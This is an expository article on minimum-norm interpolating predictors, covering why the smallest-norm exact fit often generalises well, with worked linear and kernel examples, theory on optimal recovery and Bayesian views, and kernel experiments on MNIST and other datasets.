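# Minimum-norm interpolating predictors: why the smallest-norm function that fits the training data often generalises well, and when it does not

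## What a minimum-norm interpolating predictor is

In supervised machine learning, a program uses training data, a collection of labelled inputs, to produce a predictor, which is a function that assigns a predicted label to any input. The inputs may be images of handwritten digits and the labels the digits themselves, or the inputs may be medical measurements and the label a patient's blood pressure a year later. To be useful, the predictor must generalise, meaning that it must be accurate on inputs outside the training data.

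An interpolating predictor, or interpolator, reproduces every training label exactly, including any that are wrong. Many modern models have more adjustable numbers (weights) than training examples, and such a model can usually fit the training data exactly in infinitely many ways. These fits differ away from the training data, and either a rule or chance determines which one training produces. The minimum-norm interpolating predictor is the exact fit with the smallest norm, a number that measures the size of a weight vector or the roughness of a function.

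Statisticians mostly overlooked this predictor for noisy data, according to *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), a review of the theory of exact fitting. Interest grew after a research programme at the Simons Institute in spring 2017, where the good performance of exact fits to noisy data emerged as a puzzle. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) studies the minimum-norm interpolator as the most natural exact fit. The work was motivated by deep neural networks, which seemed to predict well even after fitting noisy labels perfectly.

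### More weights than data points

The smallest useful example has one training point and two weights. The input is x = (3, 4) and its label is 10. A linear predictor multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight and adds the results, so an exact fit needs weights that satisfy

3w₁ + 4w₂ = 10.

This is one equation in two unknowns, so its solutions form a line. The weights (2, 1), (0, 2.5) and (1.2, 1.6) all fit exactly.

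The Euclidean norm of a weight vector is its length, the square root of w₁² + w₂². It is 2.5 for (0, 2.5), about 2.24 for (2, 1), and 2 for (1.2, 1.6), which is the shortest of all the exact fits. To see why, take the vector (4, −3). Its inner product with the input is 3·4 − 4·3 = 0, so adding any multiple of it to the weights leaves the training prediction unchanged. Weight changes of this kind make up the null space. Every exact fit has the form

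(1.2, 1.6) + t·(4, −3)

for some number t; the choice t = 0.2 gives (2, 1). Since (1.2, 1.6) is itself a multiple of the input (3, 4), it is perpendicular to (4, −3), and by Pythagoras the squared norm of the sum is 4 + 25t². Any t other than zero makes the weights longer.

The exact fits all predict 20 for (6, 8), which is the training input doubled, but they can differ greatly on other new inputs. For (1, 0), the prediction is 1.2 + 4t, which can be any number because the training point doesn't constrain t.

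The same idea extends to n training points and p weights. If p is larger than n and no training input is a linear combination of the others, the exact fits form a flat space of dimension p − n. A model with a million weights and ten thousand examples then has 990,000 independent directions in which its weights can move without affecting the training predictions.

### The formula and the ridge penalty

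Write the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and p columns, and the labels as a vector y. The minimum-norm interpolator then has the weights

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged. The matrix XXᵀ is small, n by n, and holds the inner products of the training inputs with one another. In the example it is the single number 3² + 4² = 25, and the formula gives (10/25)·(3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6).

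The weight vector w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y fits the training data exactly, because Xw = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = y. Any other exact fit is w + v, where v is nonzero and Xv = 0. This means v is perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to w, which is a weighted sum of those inputs. The squared norm of w + v is then the squared norm of w plus that of v, so w has the smallest norm of all exact fits. If XXᵀ has no inverse, for instance because one input appears twice, a generalised inverse (the pseudoinverse) replaces it. If the two copies have different labels, no exact fit exists, and the formula gives the smallest-norm weight vector among those that minimise the squared error.

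The same solution is the limit of ridge regression, a standard statistical method, as its penalty shrinks to zero. Ridge regression minimises the average squared training error plus a ridge penalty, λ times the squared norm of the weights, so it gives up some training accuracy for smaller weights. In the example, its solution is 10/(25 + λ)·(3, 4). With λ = 25 the weights are (0.6, 0.8), which predict 5 where the label is 10. With λ = 1 the prediction is about 9.6, and as λ shrinks to zero the weights converge to (1.2, 1.6). Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) therefore also use the name "ridgeless" least squares in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Petersen and Zech (2024), in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, bound the gap between the ridge and minimum-norm solutions. For small λ the bound is proportional to λ, and in the example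 the gap is about 0.08λ.

The limit matters because the penalised objective has infinitely many minimisers when λ is zero but only one for any positive λ.

### Why gradient descent from zero arrives there

Nobody has to ask for the smallest norm in order to get it. Gradient descent, the basic training method of machine learning, starts from some weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. For squared error and a linear predictor, one step is

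w ← w + η·Xᵀ(y − Xw),

where η is the step size and y − Xw lists the current errors on the training points. The correction is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its own error. It therefore lies in the span of the data, the set of all weighted sums of training inputs.

The weights start at zero, which lies in the span, and each step adds a vector from the span, so the weights and their limit stay in the span. If the step size is small enough for the training error to fall to zero, the limit is an exact fit within the span. Only one such fit exists, because any two would differ by a vector that is both in the span and perpendicular to it, and only the zero vector is both. The limit is therefore the minimum-norm interpolator. Hastie and colleagues prove this for any step size up to one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, which in the example means up to 0.04.

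With a step size of 0.02, each step halves the remaining error on the training point. The table shows two runs that differ only in their starting weights.

| Step | Weights from a start at (0, 0) | Weights from a start at (4, −3) | Prediction for (3, 4), both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (4, −3) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (4.6, −2.2) | 5 |
| 2 | (0.9, 1.2) | (4.9, −1.8) | 7.5 |
| 3 | (1.05, 1.4) | (5.05, −1.6) | 8.75 |
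| limit | (1.2, 1.6) | (5.2, −1.4) | 10 |

The second run ends at a different exact fit, with a norm of about 5.4. Its starting weights lie entirely in the null space, so training leaves them unchanged and the result is their sum with the minimum-norm solution. For the input (1, 0), the two trained predictors give 1.2 and 5.2. Petersen and Zech show that, in general, gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm solution plus whatever part of the start is perpendicular to the training inputs. A suitable start can therefore lead gradient descent to any exact fit, as *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) points out. A ridge penalty with any positive λ removes this dependence on the start. Gradient descent with a small enough step then converges to the ridge solution from every start, because the penalty shrinks the null-space part at each step.

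Stochastic gradient descent also stays within the span of the training inputs. It uses one training point at a time and adds a multiple of that point's input at each step, so the result follows by induction, as Hardt and Recht (2021) show in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. According to Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, every strictly convex loss leads to the same interpolator as squared error.

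Zhao (2026), in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows that rewriting the weights in different coordinates, with the training loss otherwise unchanged, can make gradient descent select the exact fit that is smallest in a different norm. Zhao also separates the question of which exact fit training selects from whether training reaches one at all. The second question is easy in the linear case, since the training errors decay exponentially, but both are harder in multilayer networks.

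### From weights to functions

Few interesting relationships are linear in the raw input, so a common approach is to compute a list of features φ(x) from each input and fit a linear predictor to those. For a single number x, the features 1, x, x² and so on make the predictor a polynomial in x. The predictor is still linear in its weights, so everything above still applies with φ(x) in place of x.

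The minimum-norm prediction depends on the inputs only through the inner products of the training inputs with each other and with the new input. One can therefore skip the features and specify the inner products directly, using a function K(x, z) that measures how similar two inputs are. Such a function is called a kernel if, for every finite set of inputs, the matrix of its values is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Two popular choices are the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2s²), and the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/s), where s sets the distance over which similarity fades. These kernels correspond to infinitely many features, but the computation involves only an n by n matrix.

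Each kernel defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS, and a norm on that space. The minimum-norm interpolator is the function of smallest RKHS norm that passes through all the training labels, and it has the form

f(z) = α₁K(x₁, z) + … + αₙK(xₙ, z), with α = K⁻¹y,

where K without arguments is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Its squared norm is αᵀKα. With the plain inner product as the kernel, the running example gives α = 10/25 = 0.4, the function 0.4·(3z₁ + 4z₂) = 1.2z₁ + 1.6z₂, and a squared norm of 0.4·25·0.4 = 4: the same predictor and the same norm of 2 as before. The Gaussian kernel gives a different exact fit to the same point, a smooth bump of height 10 centred on (3, 4) that falls towards zero in every direction.

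The representer theorem states that the best function takes this form, a sum with one term per training point. The proof repeats the argument about weights. Any function in the RKHS splits into a part within the span of the functions K(xᵢ, ·) and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part is zero at every training input, so it adds to the norm without changing the fit. Gradient descent in the function space converges to the minimum-norm interpolator if it starts anywhere in the span, including at zero, but cannot do so if it starts outside the span.

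An example with two training points and a Gaussian kernel shows why the RKHS norm measures roughness. Let k be the kernel value between the points, close to 0 if they are far apart and close to 1 if they are neighbours. If the labels are 1 and −1, the squared norm of the smallest interpolator is 2/(1 − k). This is about 2 for distant points, but 200 for neighbours with k = 0.99, because the function has to change from 1 to −1 over a short distance. If both labels are 1, the same neighbours need a squared norm of only about 1. Functions that change quickly have large norms, and the kernel determines how large. Belkin interprets the minimum-norm rule as a form of Occam's razor that chooses the smoothest function among those that fit the data perfectly.

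Many other functions also fit the data exactly. Belkin, Ma and Mandal observe that the exact fits within an RKHS are dense in the space of square-integrable functions. Some exact fit therefore comes as close as one likes, in mean square, to any square-integrable function, including one that is wrong nearly everywhere.

### Noise, risk and the covariance of the inputs

Real labels contain errors, so linear theory usually assumes that each label is y = xᵀβ + ε, where β is the vector of true weights and ε is random, with mean zero and variance σ². ε is called label noise, and it is the part of the label that no function of the input can predict. If β = (1, 1.5) in the running example, the noise-free label of (3, 4) is 9, and every interpolator reproduces the recorded label of 10, which includes noise of 1.

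The Bayes risk is the lowest expected error on new data that any predictor can reach. For squared error in this model it is σ². Belkin gives an example for classification with two classes: if coin flips replace a fraction q of the labels, in both training and test data, no classifier can have an error rate below q/2. With 80% of labels replaced, an error rate of 40% may be the best possible. Raw test error is therefore a poor measure of a method when labels are noisy, and theorists prefer the excess risk, which is the test error minus the Bayes risk or, in linear theory, minus the error of the best linear predictor.

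For a linear predictor with weights w, the excess risk is

(w − β)ᵀΣ(w − β),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the average of xxᵀ when the inputs have mean zero. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the input space, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along one of them. A mistake in the weights is costly along directions in which the inputs vary a lot and nearly free along directions in which they hardly vary. In the example the mistake is (1.2, 1.6) − (1, 1.5) = (0.2, 0.1). If new inputs vary equally in both coordinates, with variance 1, the excess risk is 0.05. If the variances are 4 and 0.25, it is about 0.16, almost all of it from the first weight.

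The mistake has two sources. One part, (0.08, −0.06), lies in the null space: the true weights have a component there that the training point cannot reveal, and the minimum-norm rule sets it to zero. The other part, (0.12, 0.16), is a multiple of the training input and comes entirely from fitting the noise. In general, as Hastie and colleagues set out, the expected excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator is the sum of a bias and a variance,

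βᵀΠΣΠβ + (σ²/n)·trace(Σ̂⁺Σ).

Here Π is the projection onto the null space, Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix estimated from the training inputs, and Σ̂⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The first term depends on the labels only through the true weights, and the second only through the noise variance.

### The textbook warning, and two kinds of preference

Statisticians have traditionally treated a perfect fit to the training data as a sign of failure. Belkin quotes a book on nonparametric statistics that rejects a procedure because it might interpolate the data, and a popular reference work that says a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Bartlett and colleagues cite a textbook that calls interpolating fits "unlikely to predict future data well at all". The reasoning is that a predictor flexible enough to fit every data point also fits the noise, so the usual advice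 is to stop short of a perfect fit.

That advice concerns the choice between exact and inexact fits, whereas choosing the smallest norm is a choice among exact fits. Belkin, Ma and Mandal propose separate terms for the two. They reserve *regularisation* for methods that change the predictions on the training data, and *inductive bias* for a preference between functions that does not change those predictions. Ridge regression with λ = 25 is regularisation, because it predicts 5 for a training label of 10. Preferring (1.2, 1.6) to (5.2, −1.4) is inductive bias, because both predict 10. Stopping gradient descent early is also regularisation. In the table above, the weights after one step from zero are (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the ridge solution for λ = 25.

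Researchers use the term "implicit regularisation" in different senses. In the survey *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (2021), Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin apply it to gradient descent's preference for the minimum-norm interpolator, because that preference is a by-product of the algorithm that nobody imposed. Belkin, Ma and Mandal use it for early stopping and similar trade-offs, and conclude that it cannot explain why interpolators do well. The two claims are compatible because they concern different senses of the term. Zhao warns that the term does not imply good predictions in either sense.

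An inductive bias need not involve a norm. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training input. It fits the training data exactly, and as the training set grows, its error rate approaches a limit that is at most twice the Bayes risk. Piecewise constant functions that fit the data exactly do not have this guarantee in general.

Belkin stresses that a predictor can generalise well without interpolating, and that in certain models some regularisation is provably better than an exact fit. Such a result does not show how the minimum-norm interpolator compares with the other exact fits, most of which generalise poorly in the linear case.

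## The argument for the smallest norm when labels carry no noise

When the labels contain no noise, the target function that generated them passes through every training point, so it is itself an interpolator. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore has a norm no larger than the target's. Much of the theoretical case for the smallest norm depends on this inequality.

### The approximation theorem

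Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, prove an error bound that covers every interpolator at once. They work in the RKHS of the Gaussian kernel. The n training inputs are independent, uniformly random points in a d-dimensional cube, and each label is the exact value of a target h* in the RKHS. With high probability, every function h in the RKHS that fits the training data exactly satisfies

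max |h(x) − h*(x)| < A·exp(−B(n/log n)^(1/d))·(‖h*‖ + ‖h‖).

The maximum is over the whole cube, so this is a stricter measure than average test error. The positive constants A and B do not depend on n or on the two functions.

The proof uses the difference f = h − h*. Since h and h* agree at the training inputs, f is zero there. By the triangle inequality, its norm is at most ‖h*‖ + ‖h‖. The remaining step is to show that a function of moderate norm with zeros throughout the cube stays close to zero everywhere.

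The fill distance is the greatest distance from any point of the cube to its nearest training input. To bound it, we divide the cube into m equal cells. The chance that all n inputs miss a given cell is at most e^(−n/m). For m = n/(2 log n) this bound is 1/n², so the chance that at least one cell is empty is below 1/n. If no cell is empty, the fill distance is at most the diagonal of a cell, which is proportional to (log n/n)^(1/d).

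A short calculation gives a weak version of the last step. In an RKHS, f(x) is the inner product of f with the function K(x, ·), so two values of f differ by at most ‖f‖ times the distance between the two kernel functions. For a Gaussian kernel of width s, that distance is at most the distance between the inputs divided by s. Every point of the cube is within the fill distance of a zero of f, so |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖ times the fill distance, divided by s. A small Gaussian norm also limits every derivative of f, and f has many zeros near each point. Belkin and colleagues use a theorem from a textbook by Holger Wendland that uses both facts to replace the linear dependence on the fill distance with an exponential one, exp(−c/fill distance).

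Only the factor ‖h*‖ + ‖h‖ in the bound differs between interpolators. It is smallest for the minimum-norm interpolator, where it is at most 2‖h*‖, and can be arbitrarily large for others. However, a smaller bound doesn't imply a smaller error, since the target has zero error but usually a larger bound than the minimum-norm interpolator. The theorem guarantees that interpolators of small norm are accurate once the inputs are dense enough, but it doesn't establish how accurate those of large norm are. With noisy labels, the target doesn't fit the training data, so the minimum-norm interpolator may have a larger norm than the target.

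### The best choice in the worst case

An older theory, optimal recovery, compares the interpolators directly. It studies how best to estimate a function from a limited number of exact measurements, and *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation* (2025) treats it as the zero-noise case of statistical estimation. Some assumption about the target is necessary because, as *Optimal Learning* (Binev, Bonito and colleagues, 2022) points out, every estimate is otherwise arbitrarily far from some function that fits the data.

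Suppose we assume only that the target's norm is at most r. In the running example, the exact fits (1.2, 1.6) + t·(4, −3) have squared norm 4 + 25t². For r = 3, the possible targets have t between about −0.45 and 0.45. They form a line segment of length 4.47, and the minimum-norm solution is its midpoint. The midpoint is at most 2.24 from the target, whereas the fit (0, 2.5), which has t = −0.3, can be as far away as 3.74, and the ends of the segment as far as 4.47. The midpoint is the same for every r, so finding it doesn't require knowing r.

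The same reasoning works in any Hilbert space, such as an RKHS. If f̂ is the minimum-norm interpolator, every other exact fit is f̂ + v, where v is zero at the training inputs and perpendicular to f̂. If f̂ + v is a possible target, so is f̂ − v, because it has the same norm. These two functions are 2‖v‖ apart, so any estimate is at least ‖v‖ away from one of them, while f̂ is exactly ‖v‖ away from both. This last step uses only the triangle inequality, so the error may be measured in a different norm from the one that defines f̂. *Fast approximation by periodic kernel-based lattice-point interpolation with application in uncertainty quantification* (2020) proves that no algorithm using the same function values, linear or not, has a smaller worst-case error than kernel interpolation.

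The smallest-norm fit has only a limited advantage over other exact fits of moderate norm, though. Binev and colleagues observe that any function inside the smallest ball containing all possible targets has at most twice the best achievable worst-case error. Every exact fit of norm at most r, including the ends of the segment in the example, is in that ball. Worst-case theory gives a strong reason to keep the norm moderate but a weaker reason to minimise it.

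Minimum-norm interpolation can be optimal in the worst case and still give poor estimates. *Nonlinear Optimal Recovery in Hilbert Spaces* (2025) defines the optimal method as the one with the smallest worst-case ratio of the error's norm to the target's norm. Minimum-norm interpolation achieves this smallest ratio, but whenever the data do not fully determine the target, the ratio is 1, the same as for always predicting zero. For example, if the target weights are (4, −3) and the only training input is (3, 4), the label is 0 and the minimum-norm interpolator predicts 0 for every input.

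More informative guarantees take the new inputs into account. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, give a modern proof of one that they trace to a 1959 paper by Michael Golomb and Hans Weinberger. In a Hilbert space,

average squared error on the new data ≤ D²·(‖f_all‖² − ‖f_train‖²).

Here f_train is the minimum-norm interpolator of the training data, and f_all is the minimum-norm interpolator of the training and new data together. D is the largest root-mean-square value, on the new inputs, of any function that has norm 1 and is zero at the training inputs. The result involves no probability. For a single new input in an RKHS, the result is an equality, and D is the distance from the new input's kernel function to the span of the training inputs' kernel functions.

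In the example, the new input (1, 0) is at distance D = 0.8 from the line through the origin and (3, 4). If the target is (2, 1), the correct label is 2 and the minimum-norm prediction is 1.2, so the squared error is 0.64. Only the weights (2, 1) fit both points, so fitting the new point as well raises the squared norm from 4 to 5, and the formula gives the same error, 0.8²·(5 − 4) = 0.64. A prediction is therefore poor when the new input is far from the span of the old ones and fitting its label requires a large increase in the norm.

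### The best choice on average

A Bayesian argument replaces the limit on the target's norm with a probability distribution over targets. The prior, which is the distribution assumed before seeing any data, is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. It has mean zero and covariance K(x, z) between its values at x and z. The posterior is the distribution after conditioning on the labels. If the labels have no noise, the posterior mean is the minimum-norm interpolator for the kernel K. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba in 1970. Because the posterior mean minimises expected squared error, no predictor has a lower average squared error than this interpolator when the target is drawn from the prior.

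With the plain inner product as the kernel, the prior in the running example makes the two weights independent standard normal variables. Given the label of 10, the weights are (1.2, 1.6) + t·(4, −3), where t is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. Every draw from this posterior fits the label exactly, and the minimum-norm solution is the average of all the draws. A fit chosen at random from the posterior has twice the expected squared distance from the target that the minimum-norm solution has, because the chosen fit and the target are independent draws from the same distribution.

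The worst-case and Bayesian theories also give the same measure of uncertainty. Kanagawa and colleagues show that the posterior standard deviation at a new input equals the largest error that minimum-norm interpolation can make there for a target of norm at most 1. At (1, 0) both are 0.8, the distance D from before. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) bounds the error for a given target by this standard deviation times a factor that depends on the gap in norm between the target and the interpolator.

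But the two theories assume different targets. In an infinite-dimensional RKHS, a draw from the Gaussian process lies outside the space with probability one, so a typical target under the Bayesian assumption has no finite norm and the approximation theorem does not cover it. Kanagawa and colleagues see no contradiction, because under suitable conditions the draws belong to a slightly larger RKHS that contains somewhat rougher functions. They also warn that the posterior standard deviation does not depend on the labels. If the target does not resemble a draw from the prior, a nominal 95% interval can contain the true value much more or much less than 95% of the time, unless the kernel has been tuned to the labels.

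### Targets for which a larger norm wins

Neither theory implies that the smallest norm is best for every target. The table compares the minimum-norm solution with another exact fit, (0, 2.5), for four possible targets, all of which give (3, 4) the label 10. The error is the squared distance between the fitted and true weights, which equals the excess risk if new inputs vary equally in all directions.

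| True weights | Norm of the target | Error of (1.2, 1.6) | Error of (0, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1 | 6.25 |
| (0.4, 2.2) | 2.24 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (−2, 4) | 4.47 | 16 | 6.25 |
| (4.4, −0.8) | 4.47 | 16 | 30.25 |

The larger-norm fit, (0, 2.5), is better for two of the four targets. It is better whenever the target lies on the same side of the minimum-norm solution as this fit and far enough from that solution, at t below −0.15.

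The first two targets, with t = 0.2 and t = −0.2, are mirror images of each other, and so are the last two, with t = −0.8 and t = 0.8. Over the first pair, the average errors are 1 for the minimum-norm solution and 3.25 for (0, 2.5). Over the second pair, they are 16 and 18.25. Both times the difference is 2.25, the squared distance between the two fits.

This holds in general. If β is the vector of true weights and Πβ its null-space part, an exact fit that differs from the minimum-norm solution by a null-space vector v has the squared weight error

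‖Πβ − v‖² = ‖Πβ‖² − 2⟨Πβ, v⟩ + ‖v‖².

The first term is the error of the minimum-norm solution. Moving away from it by v reduces the error only if the middle term outweighs the last, which requires v to point towards the hidden part of the target. If Πβ and −Πβ are equally likely, the middle term averages to zero, and moving by v increases the expected error by ‖v‖².

A symmetric prior of this kind need not favour small targets. The targets in the table's second pair are more than twice as long as the minimum-norm solution, yet that solution still has the lower average error. It does well because neither the data nor the prior gives any hint of which way to move from it. When there is such a hint, the minimum-norm solution can be a poor choice. For example, if only one of the two weights is nonzero, the target is either (0, 2.5) or (3.33, 0), so (1.2, 1.6) is certainly wrong.

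Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, obtain a similar result by randomising the fit instead of the target. Their inputs have p independent standard normal coordinates, and the number of training points n is a fixed fraction γ of p, below 1. They take the minimum-norm solution and add the null-space part of a random vector of length r, whose direction is uniformly distributed. As n and p grow, the expected test error without noise approaches

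(1 − γ)‖β‖² + (1 − γ)r².

The null space has p − n dimensions in random directions, so on average it contains a share 1 − γ of the squared length of any fixed vector. For the true weights, this share of the squared length is the first term, the error of the minimum-norm solution. The second term is the expected squared displacement. With half as many training points as weights and ‖β‖ = 2, the minimum-norm solution has an error of 2, compared with 4 for always predicting zero. A random vector of length 2 raises the error to 4, which cancels the benefit of the training data. Label noise adds a term that does not depend on the displacement.

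Random displacement can increase the risk even when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If v is as likely as −v, the displacement adds the average of vᵀΣv to the excess risk, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. This average is never negative, but it is close to zero if v lies along directions in which the inputs hardly vary, so an exact fit can have a much larger norm than the minimum and predict almost as well. The quadratic growth is also specific to linear models with squared error. In neural networks that fit their training images exactly, Muscarnera and colleagues found that test loss rose roughly with the cube of the weight norm.

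### How far Occam's razor goes

Belkin supports the minimum-norm rule by invoking Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the observations is preferable. He concedes that there is no conclusive recipe yet for choosing among interpolators.

The common defence of Occam's razor that a simple model is less likely to fit the data by coincidence, which Muscarnera and colleagues repeat, does not directly support the minimum-norm rule, because a Gaussian kernel can fit any labels exactly as long as the inputs are distinct. The existence of a fit is therefore no evidence of a pattern in the labels, but the size of the smallest norm is informative. Random labels often give neighbouring inputs very different values, which only a function of large norm can match. If the smallest exact fit still has a small norm, the labels probably follow a smooth pattern.

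The kernel determines which functions count as simple. For the single point (3, 4) with label 10, the smallest-norm fit is a linear function under the plain inner product and a bump under the Gaussian kernel. The constant function 10 has no finite norm under the Gaussian kernel, though many people would call it simpler than either. Fitting the label 1 at n inputs that are far apart takes a squared norm of about n, which grows without limit as n increases, so a function equal to 1 everywhere cannot have a finite norm. Rescaling the inputs can also change which function has the smallest norm. The norm differs from another formal measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

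The smoothest kernel is not always the best choice either. Kanagawa and colleagues note that smoother kernels can give smaller worst-case errors for targets of norm 1, but that fewer functions have a finite norm under them, which raises the risk that the target is rougher than the kernel allows. Interpolation may still converge to such a target, but at a different rate. Smoother kernels can also make the kernel matrix nearly singular when the inputs are dense, so that small rounding errors have large effects on the solution.

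Choosing the smallest norm also has a consistent bias. Without noise, the minimum-norm interpolator never has a larger norm than the target, so it errs by leaving out structure that doesn't show up in the training points. How much that matters depends on the targets that occur in practice. Belkin and colleagues claim on empirical grounds that a preference for smoothness seems appropriate for the real and synthetic problems they studied. The approximation theorem supports this claim only for targets in the RKHS.

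### The bound in many dimensions

The error bound in the approximation theorem depends on the number of training points n through (n/log n)^(1/d), and it is small only if this quantity is large. The table gives its value for two sample sizes. The last row uses the dimension of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images.

| Dimension d | n = 10,000 | n = 60,000 |
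|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,086 | 5,453 |
| 2 | 33 | 74 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 784 | 1.009 | 1.011 |

In 784 dimensions, six times as much data leaves the bound almost unchanged, because the bound depends on the fill distance, and halving that distance takes about 2^d times as many points. This factor is 1,024 in ten dimensions and about 10^236 in 784. The theorem assumes uniform inputs, which are a poor model of real images because real images occupy only a small part of the cube of possible pixel values. As it stands, however, the theorem cannot explain good predictions on such data.

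Less smooth kernels have the same difficulty. For training inputs on a regular grid, Kanagawa and colleagues give a worst-case error proportional to n^(−(s/d − 1/2)), where s measures the smoothness of the functions in the RKHS and must exceed d/2. With s = 3, ten times as many points divide the error by about 316 in one dimension, by 10 in two and by only 1.26 in five. No other interpolation method has a better worst-case rate, so the slow rate in high dimensions comes from assuming too little about the target. Binev and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the classical function classes and regard the search for better ones as an open problem.

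Raginsky and Recht derive a bound that does not contain the dimension at all. They assume that the training and test points are independent draws from one distribution, that some function f* in a Hilbert space fits all of them exactly, and that no input has a norm above R (in an RKHS, the norm of its kernel function). By the Golomb–Weinberger inequality, the squared error on the next point is at most R² times the increase in squared norm needed to fit it. These increases can never add up to more than ‖f*‖², because f* fits every point. The expected squared error, averaged over training sets of 1 to n points, is therefore at most

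‖f*‖²R²/n.

If f* has norm 10 and R is 1, then 10,000 points bring this average down to 0.01, whether the inputs have two coordinates or a million. This assumes that ‖f*‖ is moderate, which is much more restrictive in many dimensions than in few. Training data can provide evidence against that assumption but cannot confirm it, because the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator is only a lower limit on ‖f*‖. If the square of the interpolator's norm keeps growing in proportion to n, the bound never becomes small.

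## Kernel machines trained to zero error on MNIST and other data

The guarantees above mostly assume noiseless labels, and the approximation theorem is too weak to be useful in hundreds of dimensions, so the case for minimum-norm interpolators on real data depends on experiments. Belkin, Ma and Mandal presented the first systematic set at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018. Others had reported kernel methods that did best with a tiny ridge penalty or none, but Belkin and his colleagues said nobody had examined how general the pattern was. They wanted to know whether simpler models can also predict well when they fit the training data exactly, as neural networks do. They chose kernel machines, which are equivalent to two-layer networks with a fixed first layer.

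### Six real datasets, two kernels, two ways of training

Besides MNIST, the study used two image datasets, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). It also used two datasets of recorded speech, TIMIT and HINT-S, and one of posts to online discussion groups, 20 Newsgroups. The inputs have between 100 and 1,024 dimensions. The study coded each label as a vector of zeros and ones and fitted it by squared error, once with a Gaussian kernel and once with a Laplacian kernel. It chose the width of each kernel by cross-validation on a small subsample, keeping the width that best predicted held-out examples. The norm that the interpolator minimises depends on this width, so it was already tuned to the data.

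They trained each classifier in two ways. The direct method solves the linear system Kα = y from the first section, and on MNIST it brought the average squared training error down to about 10⁻²⁷, the limit of the computer's precision. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of examples, so they used only part of SVHN, TIMIT and HINT-S. The iterative method, EigenPro, is an accelerated form of stochastic gradient descent. They recorded its errors after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 epochs, or passes through the training data.

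The table gives test errors in per cent. "Best epoch" is the lowest of the five errors recorded during iterative training, and "exact fit" is the error of the direct solution.

| Dataset | Training examples | Gaussian, best epoch | Gaussian, exact fit | Laplacian, best epoch | Laplacian, exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50.74 | 51.56 | 48.79 | 48.75 |
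| SVHN | 20,000 | 23.82 | 24.30 | 23.47 | 23.54 |
| TIMIT | 50,000 | 36.56 | 36.61 | 36.50 | 36.51 |
| HINT-S | 20,000 | 13.10 | 13.67 | 12.67 | 12.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 16,000 | 36.15 | 38.75 | 34.20 | 33.95 |

With the Laplacian kernel, stopping at the best epoch lowered test error by at most 0.07 percentage points compared with the exact fit, and on three datasets the exact fit had slightly lower test error than every recorded epoch. With the Gaussian kernel, early stopping lowered test error by less than one point on five datasets and by 2.6 points on 20 Newsgroups. These figures overstate the benefit of early stopping because they are for the epoch with the lowest test error, which can't be identified in advance.

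On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian classifier misclassified 18.7% of the training images and 57.9% of the test images after one epoch. After 20 epochs it classified every training image correctly, and its test error fell to 51.2%, slightly above a low of 50.7% after five epochs. Fitting the remaining 18.7% of the training images should have increased the test error, according to the textbook warning about overfitting.

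None of these classifiers was the best available. The lowest published error on MNIST was then under 0.3%, and an error of about 50% on CIFAR-10 is poor, though far better than the 90% that guessing gives. The results support only the claim that, for a given kernel, test error is little or no higher with an exact fit than with early stopping.

### Adding noise to the labels

A sceptic could reply that the labels in these datasets contain almost no noise, in which case older theory already covers exact fits. Belkin, Ma and Mandal therefore replaced a fraction ε of the labels with random ones. This doesn't change which classifier is best, but with k equally likely replacement classes it raises the Bayes error from b to

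ε(k − 1)/k + (1 − ε)b.

For MNIST, where b is close to zero, replacing 10% of the labels raises the lowest possible error to about 9%. The table compares the test errors of the kernel interpolators and the nearest-neighbour rule on MNIST, in per cent.

| Exact fit | 500 images, no added noise | 15,000 images, no added noise | 500 images, 10% noise | 15,000 images, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
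| Gaussian kernel | 9.35 | 2.07 | 20.98 | 12.16 |
| Laplacian kernel | 11.27 | 2.39 | 21.08 | 11.41 |
| Nearest neighbour | 14.55 | 4.60 | 28.90 | 21.21 |

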